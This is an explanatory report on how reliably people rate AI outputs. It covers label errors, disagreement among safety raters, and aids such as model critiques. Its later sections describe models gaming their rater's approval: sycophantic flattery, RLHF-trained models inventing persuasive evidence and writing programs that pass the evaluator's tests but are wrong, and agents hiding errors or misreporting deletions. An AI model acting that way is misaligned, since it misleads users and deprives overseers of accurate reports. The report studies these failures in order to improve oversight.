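FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, had errors on a similar scale. In a June 2026 revision, Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Unlike the 59.4%, this figure covers the whole benchmark. An error could be in a problem's wording rather than its answer, so the share of wrong answers may be lower than 42%. Neither figure measures how often experts misjudge an ordinary AI answer, which may be much easier to check than a research-level proof or a set of hidden tests.

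Errors like these can make a capable system look worse than it is. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9% at the time of the audit, which left about 95 failures. If those failures had included all 82 problems the auditors rejected, only about 13 would have been the system's own errors.

Faulty gold labels can also make raters look less accurate than they are. Suppose a rater judges whether answers are correct with 90% accuracy, but 16% of the gold labels are wrong and the two kinds of error are independent. The rater's verdicts will match the labels only 77% of the time. If the rater and the expert who wrote the labels tend to make the same mistakes, the verdicts will match more often, and the rater may seem more accurate than they are.

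## How reliably do raters judge whether an output is safe?

Raters' agreement about whether an AI output is safe ranges from little better than chance to fairly good, and it tends to be higher when they have detailed rules to apply. Their accuracy is harder to measure because safety is only partly a matter of fact.

### Three judgements in one

A safety rating can combine questions of fact, policy and values. Factual questions include whether instructions would work or a dose is dangerous. The policy question is whether the answer breaks the developer's rule. Questions of values include whether the answer is offensive, or too cold to someone in distress. Only the factual questions have a gold label in the ordinary sense, which a test or a specialist can supply. The people who wrote the rule can say what they meant by it, but nobody has similar authority over questions of values.

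Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they have felt worthless since losing their job. They have taken a night-time cold remedy and a sleeping tablet, still can't sleep, and ask whether they can take another tablet. The chatbot sympathises, says one more will do no harm, and suggests phoning a friend in the morning. Three careful raters score the answer from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe):

| Rater | Score | Reason | Source of the disagreement | What could settle it |
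|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ewa, a pharmacist | 1 | The remedy and the tablets contain the same sedative, so another tablet could exceed the safe dose | Fact | The ingredients and dose limits |
| Femi | 3 | The guidelines require a crisis line for users "at risk", and he thinks "worthless" is a sign of risk | Policy | Whoever wrote the guidelines |
| Grace | 5 | The answer is warm, and she cares more about warmth than about caution | Values | Nothing |

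Femi and Grace would presumably lower their scores if they knew what Ewa knows. Their average score of 3 makes a dangerous answer look mediocre. Values can also depend on factual beliefs. If Grace prefers warmth because she believes crisis lines put people off, researchers could test that belief.

Many published safety scores mainly measure compliance with a policy, and whether that compliance protects users is a separate factual question. *AILuminate* (2025) describes a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons in which all annotators must apply the same rules. It also states that the benchmark's hazard categories were not designed to assess the risk of actual harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) likewise reports how often replies comply with the company's own guides to desired behaviour.

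### The DICES dataset and its successors

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected an unusually large number of safety ratings for each of 1,340 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In the more closely studied part, 123 Americans from a range of age and ethnic groups each rated the same 350 conversations. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast, leaving 104.

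Raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. A rating counted as "unsafe" if any answer was "yes", and 33% of ratings were unsafe. Because one "yes" was enough, a rater who wrongly answered "yes" to a random 2% of the questions would call 28% of harmless conversations unsafe (1 − 0.98¹⁶). For the other 990 conversations, the overall question reproduced in *SimBench* (2025) is whether a reply is unsafe for any reason, so a "yes" doesn't show whether the rater objected to a falsehood, a slur or something else.

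The raters' majority verdict differed from an expert's label on 34% of the 350 conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe" on 30% of all conversations, while the reverse happened on only 4%. If the expert labelled half the conversations unsafe, as the sampling plan suggests, the majority had a hit rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 8%. That gives a d' of about 1.2 and a strong bias towards "safe" (c of +0.8). Part of this bias comes from the voting rule, since a conversation that 45% of raters call unsafe still counts as safe. The experts also wrote guidelines for raters, so their labels may reflect policy more than the crowd's verdicts did.

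Agreement varied somewhat with raters' backgrounds. On one measure, Latine raters agreed with each other more than other groups did. On two other measures, white raters agreed most and multiracial raters least. These groups had only 13 to 25 members each. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports an overall Krippendorff's alpha (like kappa, but for any number of raters) of 0.24 for DICES and finds that demographics only weakly predict the ratings. People of similar background must therefore have disagreed a good deal too. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere differences from rater error and poor task design.

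Newer datasets extend this approach to images and to users' requests. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) collected 31,980 ratings of 1,000 generated images and their prompts from raters in 30 demographic groups, and inter-rater reliability was again 0.24. In one of the datasets used in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025), trained raters followed guidelines to label images safe or unsafe, while crowdworkers scored how harmful the images seemed to them. Two such groups may disagree because they were asked different questions, as well as because they hold different opinions. *Just a strange pic* (2025) invited its 637 annotators to comment freely, to study how they reasoned when the task's definition of safety conflicted with their own.

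*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Features of the prompts, such as a threat to children, explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. Raters' traits explained about 2%, or 7% when the statistical model included combinations of traits. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, while more educated, male or liberal raters gave lower ones.

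Li and colleagues conclude that disagreement is not simply noise. The effects of these traits support that conclusion but account for only a small part of the disagreement. The researchers deliberately chose many borderline prompts, so people would probably disagree less about ordinary requests. Because nobody rated the replies, the results don't show how people judge a system that refuses a harmful request.

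### Specialist raters

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) scores AI replies in health conversations against criteria such as whether the reply refers an emergency appropriately. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether replies met these criteria. Physicians split in 22.5% of cases. Because they answered "met" 77% of the time, two of them would agree about 65% of the time by chance. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore only a little under 0.4. OpenAI reported lower agreement, 55% to 75%, probably because its measure gives the rarer verdict as much weight as the common one.

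Removing the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points, so a few outliers do not explain the splits. Missing information mattered more. Physicians split in 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording, compared with 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. The rate was 13.4% when the only uncertainty was in medical knowledge itself, perhaps because physicians can agree that a good reply acknowledges it. Even so, these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

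Studies of mental-health replies have produced both the highest and the lowest agreement among specialists. The statistics in the table are not directly comparable.

| Study | Raters and material | Agreement | What the researchers did about disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Usually two physicians per case | Kappa just under 0.4 | Kept both verdicts; most splits were ties |
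| Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* | Three psychiatrists, 360 replies | Intraclass correlation 0.09–0.30 | Left them unresolved and interviewed the raters |
| *What Users Cannot See* (2026) | Two experts, 60 replies | Kappa 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing, 0.40 for endorsing | Averaged the two scores |
| Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* | Three clinicians per conversation, 90 conversations | Alpha 0.77 | Took the majority; a psychologist's rating decided the one three-way split |

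OpenAI also had more than 1,800 replies reviewed by psychiatrists and psychologists, who agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. If they found half the replies desirable, kappa would be about 0.42 to 0.54. It would be lower if one verdict were much more common.

The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed despite a 90-minute session to align their standards. The intraclass correlation is roughly the share of variation in scores due to differences between replies, so a value of 0.09 means that scores depended more on the rater than on the reply. But the correlation can also be low because the replies are similar in quality. One psychiatrist's average was above 4.7 out of 5 on both harm scales, which left little variation to measure. On average, the psychiatrists' scores differed from their shared mean by about 0.6 points for replies about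 hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, and by 0.46 for replies about ADHD.

In interviews, one psychiatrist put avoiding harm first, another wanted replies that would keep people seeking help, and a third stressed cultural context. They disagreed most about whether replies respected the limits of an AI system. The third psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2 because few explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The first psychiatrist was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

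Jafari and colleagues call this an irreducible conflict of values. But a written rule could settle which replies pass, leaving only the question of whether the rule is good. For example, the VERA-MH rubric, which Bentley and colleagues tested, classes the lack of such a reminder as "suboptimal" but unlikely to cause harm.

Clinicians agreed more often on VERA-MH ratings as its developers refined the benchmark. In an early trial in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), clinicians with limited training gave matching ratings only 36% to 48% of the time, depending on the aspect of safety. In Bentley and colleagues' study, clinicians agreed about 75% of the time. *VERA-MH* (2026) attributes the increase to narrower questions and a structure that leads raters through them in order. The clinicians also received feedback between batches, and all worked for Spring Health, the company behind the benchmark,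 so outsiders might agree less.

Raters may not need specialist knowledge once the criteria are clear. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), raters reached substantial agreement when judging replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. Clinicians had helped to write the criteria, but the researchers propose using domain experts as raters in future work.

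When clinicians disagreed in Bentley and colleagues' study, the most common split was between the opposite ratings "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm", which accounted for 27.5% of disagreements. The scoring rule may contribute, because a single harmful item puts the reply in the worst category for that aspect of safety. Two clinicians who disagree about only one item can therefore give opposite ratings.

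### Is disagreement noise or information?

Developers commonly average ratings or take a majority vote, which treats disagreement as noise. If each rating is a reply's true score plus independent error, averaging more raters brings the result closer to the true score. When one rater's reliability is r, the reliability of the average of k raters is:

R = kr/[1 + (k − 1)r]

In Jafari and colleagues' study, pooled reliability was 0.27 for one psychiatrist and 0.53 for the average of three, as the formula predicts. Reaching 0.9 would take about 25 psychiatrists. When they rated the limits of an AI system, one psychiatrist's reliability was only 0.087, so reaching 0.9 would take about 95. Those averages would be repeatable but not necessarily correct.

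Others argue that disagreement is information, which a majority label destroys. Jafari and colleagues point out that an average of incompatible clinical outlooks may match nobody's judgement. On this view, a safety score should show how verdicts were distributed and who objected. The choice can change which system looks safer, as two invented systems show:

| System | How people judge its replies | Replies a majority calls safe | Average share of "safe" votes |
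|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30% of raters object to every reply | 100% | 70% |
| Y | All raters approve 80% of replies and object to the other 20% | 80% | 80% |

The majority score correctly ranks X as safer if the objections to X are random mistakes. But if the same 30% of people object every time, X may be failing nearly a third of its users, and a score of 100% would not show this.

Showing raters the same item twice would help separate these cases, because a rater who changes their verdict is not expressing a settled value. Neither HealthBench nor Jafari and colleagues did this. Even specialists can be inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists repeated their own verdict on only 53% of biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reanalysed the PluriHarms ratings and found 100-point swings in ratings between prompts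 that had the same dangerous content but different wording. Such extremes may be rare, but differences in values don't easily explain them.

Both positions are therefore partly right, and the best response depends on the kind of disagreement. In the sleeping-tablet example, a developer should follow the pharmacist on the dose, even if a hundred others disagree with her, and should clarify the rule about crisis lines. The developer should report a range of opinion only for the disagreement about warmth.

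### What raters cannot know or see

Lay raters often can't tell whether technical advice is dangerous or only sounds dangerous. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* gives nuclear reactors and cyberattacks as examples, and argues that raters without the relevant knowledge may form an opinion only because they were asked for one. They may reject harmless textbook material because it mentions a reactor, or approve dangerous instructions written in dull language.

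Specialists can judge more of the content, but not everything that determines the risk. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) reports that Google asked experts whether its Gemini models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The danger also depends on what a person could do with an accurate answer, and biosecurity experts disagree substantially about how much risk AI adds.

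A rater who reads a single reply can't see some of its consequences. A psychiatrist in Jafari and colleagues' study noted that telling someone "you're doing fine" might feel supportive but delay treatment for years. Another said that raters have to imagine who is receiving a reply, and different raters may imagine different people.

The problem is starker with AI agents, which take actions such as running commands or changing files. Suppose an agent has to free up space on a server. In one run it deletes temporary files, and in another it also deletes the only backup. Both times it reports that it removed unneeded files. A rater who sees only the report can't tell the two runs apart, so the hit rate equals the false alarm rate and d' is zero, however skilled the rater is. A log of the agent's commands would show the deletion, but the rater would also need to know that no other backup existed.

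## What happens when AI systems are trained on judgements that can be swayed?

Training an AI system on people's judgements can teach it to win approval without being right more often. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in 2025 because it flattered users, which the company attributed partly to training on their feedback. In the best-known experiment, evaluators accepted many more wrong answers after the model was trained. However, faults in the experiment's set-up make it a poor guide to the usual size of the effect.

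### A preference for agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear rather than what is accurate. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports it in all five assistants tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it.

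Developers had trained all five on human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in the feedback. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from a dataset Anthropic had used for training and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features. They then used these features to predict which response raters had chosen. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although raters also favoured truthful responses. No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

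A six-point bias among raters can matter more in training than in any one comparison. If two answers are otherwise equal, raters might pick the agreeable one 56% of the time instead of 50%. The reward model would then score that answer slightly higher, and a system trained to maximise the score could learn to give agreeable answers far more than 56% of the time.

Sharma and colleagues also tested 266 misconceptions. For each, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment, and crowdworkers chose between a reply that explained the error and one that persuasively agreed with it. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeable reply higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. The agreeable replies were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked the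 best of 4,096 attempts for each.

In a further test, the reward model picked one of 4,096 replies from a model that the researchers had prompted to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, it picked a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. A perfect judge would have done so about 25% of the time, presumably because no truthful reply was available. The reward model therefore failed to pick an available truthful reply for about half of these misconceptions.

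The crowdworkers in this study were not the users who held the misconceptions, and they could not look anything up. Their mistakes show that a persuasive falsehood can fool people with no stake in it, so the mistakes are not evidence of wishful thinking.

Raters' preferences are probably only part of the cause of sycophancy. Some forms of sycophancy increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. When Sharma and colleagues instead used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 ordinary replies, two forms became less common.

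In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text seldom dropped an answer when the user objected, but every version with later training did so. This training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, before developers use any preferences between responses. Some of the sycophancy may therefore come from the examples.

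### Flattery about one's own conduct

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, criticise research on sycophancy for not evaluating how people perceive the models' replies. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide some of the missing evidence in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, in which people rated replies addressed to them.

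They ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who received sycophantic replies felt more in the right, by 1.0 to 2.1 points on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, but they trusted the system more and were more inclined to use it again.

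Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in a preprint that participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, both in an imagined dispute and in a live chat. Training a model on such ratings would push it towards taking the user's side, which current models already tend to do. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, 11 current models affirmed the writer's actions 51% of the time on average.

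### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) states that the new version flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

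OpenAI's first explanation, quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a later post, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". ChatGPT's new memory feature made the effect stronger, according to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*.

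*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI launched it after users responded well in A/B tests, which compare two versions on live users. Users' immediate reactions had helped both to train the model and to decide whether to release it. Such tests are poorly suited to finding a fault caused by training on similar reactions.

This is OpenAI's own account, and several changes coincided, so it is uncertain how much the thumbs-up ratings contributed. The ratings also came from users of the product. Paid raters who follow written guidelines may be less susceptible to flattery, although they can still approve wrong answers.

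### Wish, belief or courtesy?

People may prefer a flattering reply because they want it to be true (desirability bias), because it fits what they already think (confirmation bias), or simply because they enjoy courtesy. In most studies of sycophancy, the agreeable reply is welcome, consistent with people's beliefs and polite, so a preference for it could have any of these causes.

The first two come apart when people think badly of themselves. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and receives the reply "You did what's right for you". The reply contradicts the user's stated belief but is probably welcome. Researchers could recruit people who believe they were at fault in a quarrel, and offer them two choices between replies. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

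| Choice | Desirability bias | Confirmation bias | Liking for courtesy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blunt "You did nothing wrong" or a kind "You were at fault" | "Nothing wrong" | "At fault" | "At fault" |
| A kind "You did nothing wrong" or a blunt "You were at fault" | "Nothing wrong" | "At fault" | "Nothing wrong" |

The researchers should also ask raters which reply is more accurate and, separately, which one they would rather receive. Someone can enjoy reassurance without believing it, and a thumbs-up doesn't show whether they believed the reply or only enjoyed it.

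Some evidence suggests that courtesy is not the main explanation. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied both the tone and content of the replies. A warm, human-like tone did not significantly affect how strongly participants felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. Tone could still affect how highly people rate a reply, since a rating and a change of mind are different outcomes. In another experiment, the adviser's agreement had a stronger effect on participants who saw the adviser as objective, which suggests that they took its agreement partly as evidence.

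These results show that people tend to prefer agreement, but not whether the reason is desirability bias, confirmation bias or both. Participants who felt wronged in a real conflict probably both believed they were right and hoped to be told so.

### How approval can rise while accuracy stands still

An invented example shows what can happen when a developer trains a model on raters' approval. The model answers 60% of questions correctly. Raters approve 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. If q is the share of right answers, a the share of these that raters approve, and f the share of wrong answers that they approve, then:

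Overall approval = qa + (1 − q)f

Raters therefore approve 66% of the answers (0.54 + 0.12), and 18% of the approved answers are wrong (0.12/0.66). Now suppose that training's only effect is to make the wrong answers more convincing, so that raters approve 54% of them. The table compares this with a case in which the model really improves and reaches the same approval rate.

| | Before training | Wrong answers become more convincing | Model becomes more accurate |
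|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 60% | 60% | 76% |
| Right answers approved | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong answers approved | 30% | 54% | 30% |
| Overall approval | 66% | 76% | 76% |
| Approved answers that are wrong | 18% | 29% | 10% |

A developer who tracked only approval could not tell the last two columns apart, even though the share of approved answers that are wrong has nearly halved in one and risen by more than half in the other.

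In this example, the raters' d' for telling wrong answers from right ones falls from about 1.8 to 1.2 because the answers have changed, not because the raters have become less careful. A developer who measured the raters' reliability before training and assumed it still held would overestimate the model.

The example also suggests that training is most likely to go wrong when the model lacks the ability or the information to find the right answer. Correcting a wrong answer raises its chance of approval from 30% to 90%, while making it more convincing raises the chance only to 54%. But a model that can't find the right answer can gain approval only by making the wrong one more convincing.

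### An experiment with timed evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with real people. They trained small language models with RLHF on two tasks and compared how well evaluators judged the answers before and after training.

In the reading task, QuALITY, the model received a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had established the correct answers. In the programming task, APPS, the model wrote a program to solve a problem. The program counted as correct if it passed all of its tests, 34 on average.

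The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers through the freelance site Upwork and 10 students who knew the programming language Python. The readers had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), or nearly 4,000 words, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. The students could write and run their own tests, and had ten minutes to judge a program. Everyone earned more for correct judgements, and nobody knew whether an answer came from before or after training.

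For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other from users' general preferences on Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people wrote only 2.4 tests per program on average and kept them simple. Correctness barely changed after training, but approval rose in every case:

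| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved, before → after | Judgements in error, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

False approvals rose by 24.1 percentage points on reading questions and 18.3 points on programs. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers calculated these increases from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The evaluators' error rate of 58.5% was worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

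Lack of effort does not explain the decline. Readers used the full three minutes before and after the AI's training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the programs the AI wrote after training (558 seconds versus 540) and tested them slightly more. The decline was also not limited to a few gullible people, since between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after training, depending on the task and reward.

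The wrong answers misled people in different ways depending on the task. In the reading task, the models invented evidence both before and after training, but what they invented after training was more persuasive. One answer about open-access publishing supported the wrong choice with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator accepted it because the figures seemed to settle the question. The trained models also selected real quotations that favoured their answers. Their arguments contradicted themselves less often, so evaluators less often saw one of the easiest signs of a mistake.

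After training, incorrect programs often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator had written, whereas before training they typically failed the first. They also became harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The earlier program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but it was clearer and its mistake was visible.

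When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the misleading answers came from flaws in the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

### Faults in the training set-up

Researchers dispute how far those flaws resemble ordinary ones. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found what they consider major bugs.

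In the reading task, both reward models scored answers using only the question, the two options and the argument from the model in training. They were not given the passage, so they could reward an argument for seeming convincing but could not check it. The model in training was given only the beginning of each passage. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 89% of these shortened passages did not contain enough information to determine the answer.

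The model therefore had little chance of improving its accuracy, and the reward model could not have detected an improvement. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained models gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. With two options, always giving the same letter is right about half the time whatever the passage contains, and only the accompanying argument can raise the reward.

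They then corrected one of the three experiments, the reading task with general preferences. They gave both models the whole passage, which required switching from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 because Llama 2 could not process that much text. They also prompted the model to reason before answering and revised the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose to about 70% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. The reward also rose, at least partly because the model gave more correct answers.

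In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and instructions but restored the missing text. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as they expected, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore can't fully explain that pattern, and the choice of model or instructions must also matter. Their definition of reward hacking is fairly narrow, because it requires accuracy to fall. A model that became more persuasive while its accuracy stayed the same would not meet this definition, but would still lead evaluators to approve more wrong answers.

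In a statement published with the critique, the original team said that popular training software commonly cuts long text, and that they had withheld the passage on purpose to imitate raters with too little time to check a long document. They added that they had not instructed the model to deceive anyone or directly rewarded it for doing so, and they stood by their description of the effect as unintended. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper did not mention these choices, and that a developer would normally treat them as faults to fix.

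Both sides are partly right. Raters often lack the time to check a source, and a reward model that is not given the source partly reproduces that limitation. But hurried raters can still search the passage for a quotation, as the evaluators in this experiment could. Withholding most of the passage from the model being trained is harder to defend, because it does not imitate any weakness in the raters.

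The human evaluators did accept more wrong answers from these trained models. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, and nothing they found suggests that the evaluators' verdicts were recorded wrongly. But after their critique, the experiment no longer supports a claim that a well-run training process would usually have this effect, or one of this size.

The criticism weakens the programming result less. Between 30 and 35% of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a strict limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. The critics would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect, but they did not run a corrected version. They accept that the incentive exists, and regard it as clear in theory and already visible in systems trained on users' feedback. Both teams used models with seven or eight billion parameters, so the size of the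 effect in current systems remains unknown.

### When raters see only part of what happened

Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the evidence they needed in front of them, so more time and expertise would have helped. Other raters never see the evidence they need, a situation that *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), by Leon Lang and colleagues, analyses mathematically.

Suppose that G is the true value of what an AI system did. The rater sees only an observation, o, such as a log or a final report, and must guess at the events, s, that lie behind it. If B(s|o) is the probability that the rater gives to each possible course of events, the rater judges the observation by its expected value:

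G_obs = the sum of B(s|o) × G(s) over all possible s

Even with unlimited comparisons from a perfectly consistent rater, ordinary RLHF would learn G_obs instead of G. It would then train the system to produce whatever raters believe is good.

Lang and colleagues' proof compares two systems, one with the highest true value (G) and one with the highest apparent value (G_obs). The second has at least as much apparent value as the first and at most as much true value, so unless they tie on both, the gap between apparent and true value is larger for the second. That gap equals the amount by which raters overestimate the system on average, minus the amount by which they underestimate it. Training for apparent value must therefore increase overestimation, reduce underestimation, or both.

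The earlier example with 60% accuracy follows the same rule if approval counts as 1 and rejection as 0. Before training, approval exceeds accuracy by 6 points because 12% of all answers are wrong but approved, while 6% are right but rejected. After training, the share that is wrong but approved rises to 21.6%, and the gap grows to 15.6 points.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installing software can hide error messages from a log. The numbers here are invented. The rater believes that 10% of empty logs conceal an error. An empty log is worth 1 if there was no error and −2 if one was hidden, so its expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2), or 0.7.

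| What the agent does | What the rater sees | True value | Rater's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs the software | Empty log | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Fails and leaves the error visible | Error message | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Fails and hides the error | Empty log | −2.0 | 0.7 |
| Installs the software and spends extra time documenting it | Detailed proof | 0.9 | 0.9 |

An agent trained on these estimates would learn to hide its failures, which the paper calls deceptive inflation. It would also learn to document its successes, even though the extra work makes the result slightly worse. The paper calls this overjustification. Neither requires the agent to intend to deceive, because training reinforces whatever receives the higher estimate.

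A more suspicious rater might not remove the incentive to hide failures. Suppose half of all installations fail and the agent hides every failure. A rater who knew this would value an empty log at −0.5, still better than the −1.0 for an honest error message. In this example, hiding failures stops improving the agent's score only when the rater believes that more than two-thirds of empty logs conceal an error, and by then honest successes also receive a very low score.

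The proof shows which way training pushes a system, but not how strongly. A system may lack the skill to exploit what raters can't see, or developers may stop training before it learns to. The proof also assumes that raters' beliefs stay fixed during training, but real raters may discover a trick and start checking for it.

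## Which aids make human rating more reliable?

Raters judge AI answers more accurately when they can see evidence than when they see only the answer. Aids that give an AI system's opinion can reveal errors people would miss, but they often mislead people when that opinion is wrong. Reported accuracy gains range from about 4 to 28 percentage points, partly because some raters could know very little without help.

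### Critiques that point out flaws

A critique is a model's list of possible faults in an answer, which the rater can check one by one. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), labelers who saw critiques found more flaws in about the same time. The increase was largest for minor flaws, but labelers also found a greater number of serious ones. They also rated the answers lower, which could mean that they detected flaws better or that they were more inclined to find fault.

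*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) measured detection more directly. OpenAI's contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and recorded the changes, so each program had at least one known bug. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience programming in Python, then reviewed the programs. They could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program, but they caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a GPT-4-based model trained to write critiques.

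The models also invented bugs. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false and trivial complaints. Contractors who could edit CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than unaided contractors, with fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own reviews. Their reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's, so the contractors contributed mainly by deleting bad comments.

That contribution matters most when real errors are rare, because most warnings can then be false, just as they can when fakes are rare. For example, a critic might report a serious bug in 80% of the programs that have one and 20% of those that don't. If 10% of programs have a serious bug, a rater who accepted every warning would misjudge 20% of programs, twice as many as a rater who approved everything.

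McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers.

The fourfold difference overstates how much a critique helps a rater, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. If it flagged half of all the answers, that 24% would be 12% of the total. Raters may also become harsher after reading an objection, even a false one. Researchers could measure this effect by showing raters invented criticisms of correct answers.

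### Explanations and sources

An explanation gives the rater a verdict and reasons for it. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 80 people each judged 20 claims, half of them true. Crowdworkers had written the claims from Wikipedia articles, aiming to fool readers. One group saw only the claim, and three others also saw Wikipedia passages, an explanation by ChatGPT, or both. A fifth group saw two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

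ChatGPT's single explanations reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The table shows participants' accuracy when that verdict was right and when it was wrong. The overall figures for the last two rows are estimates from the other two columns.

| What participants saw | Correct overall | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
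| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | about 69% | 73% | 56% |

Reading explanations was as useful on average as reading passages, and took 1.0 minutes per claim instead of 2.5. But people who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who had no help. Those who read explanations would have been right slightly more often if they had always accepted ChatGPT's verdict.

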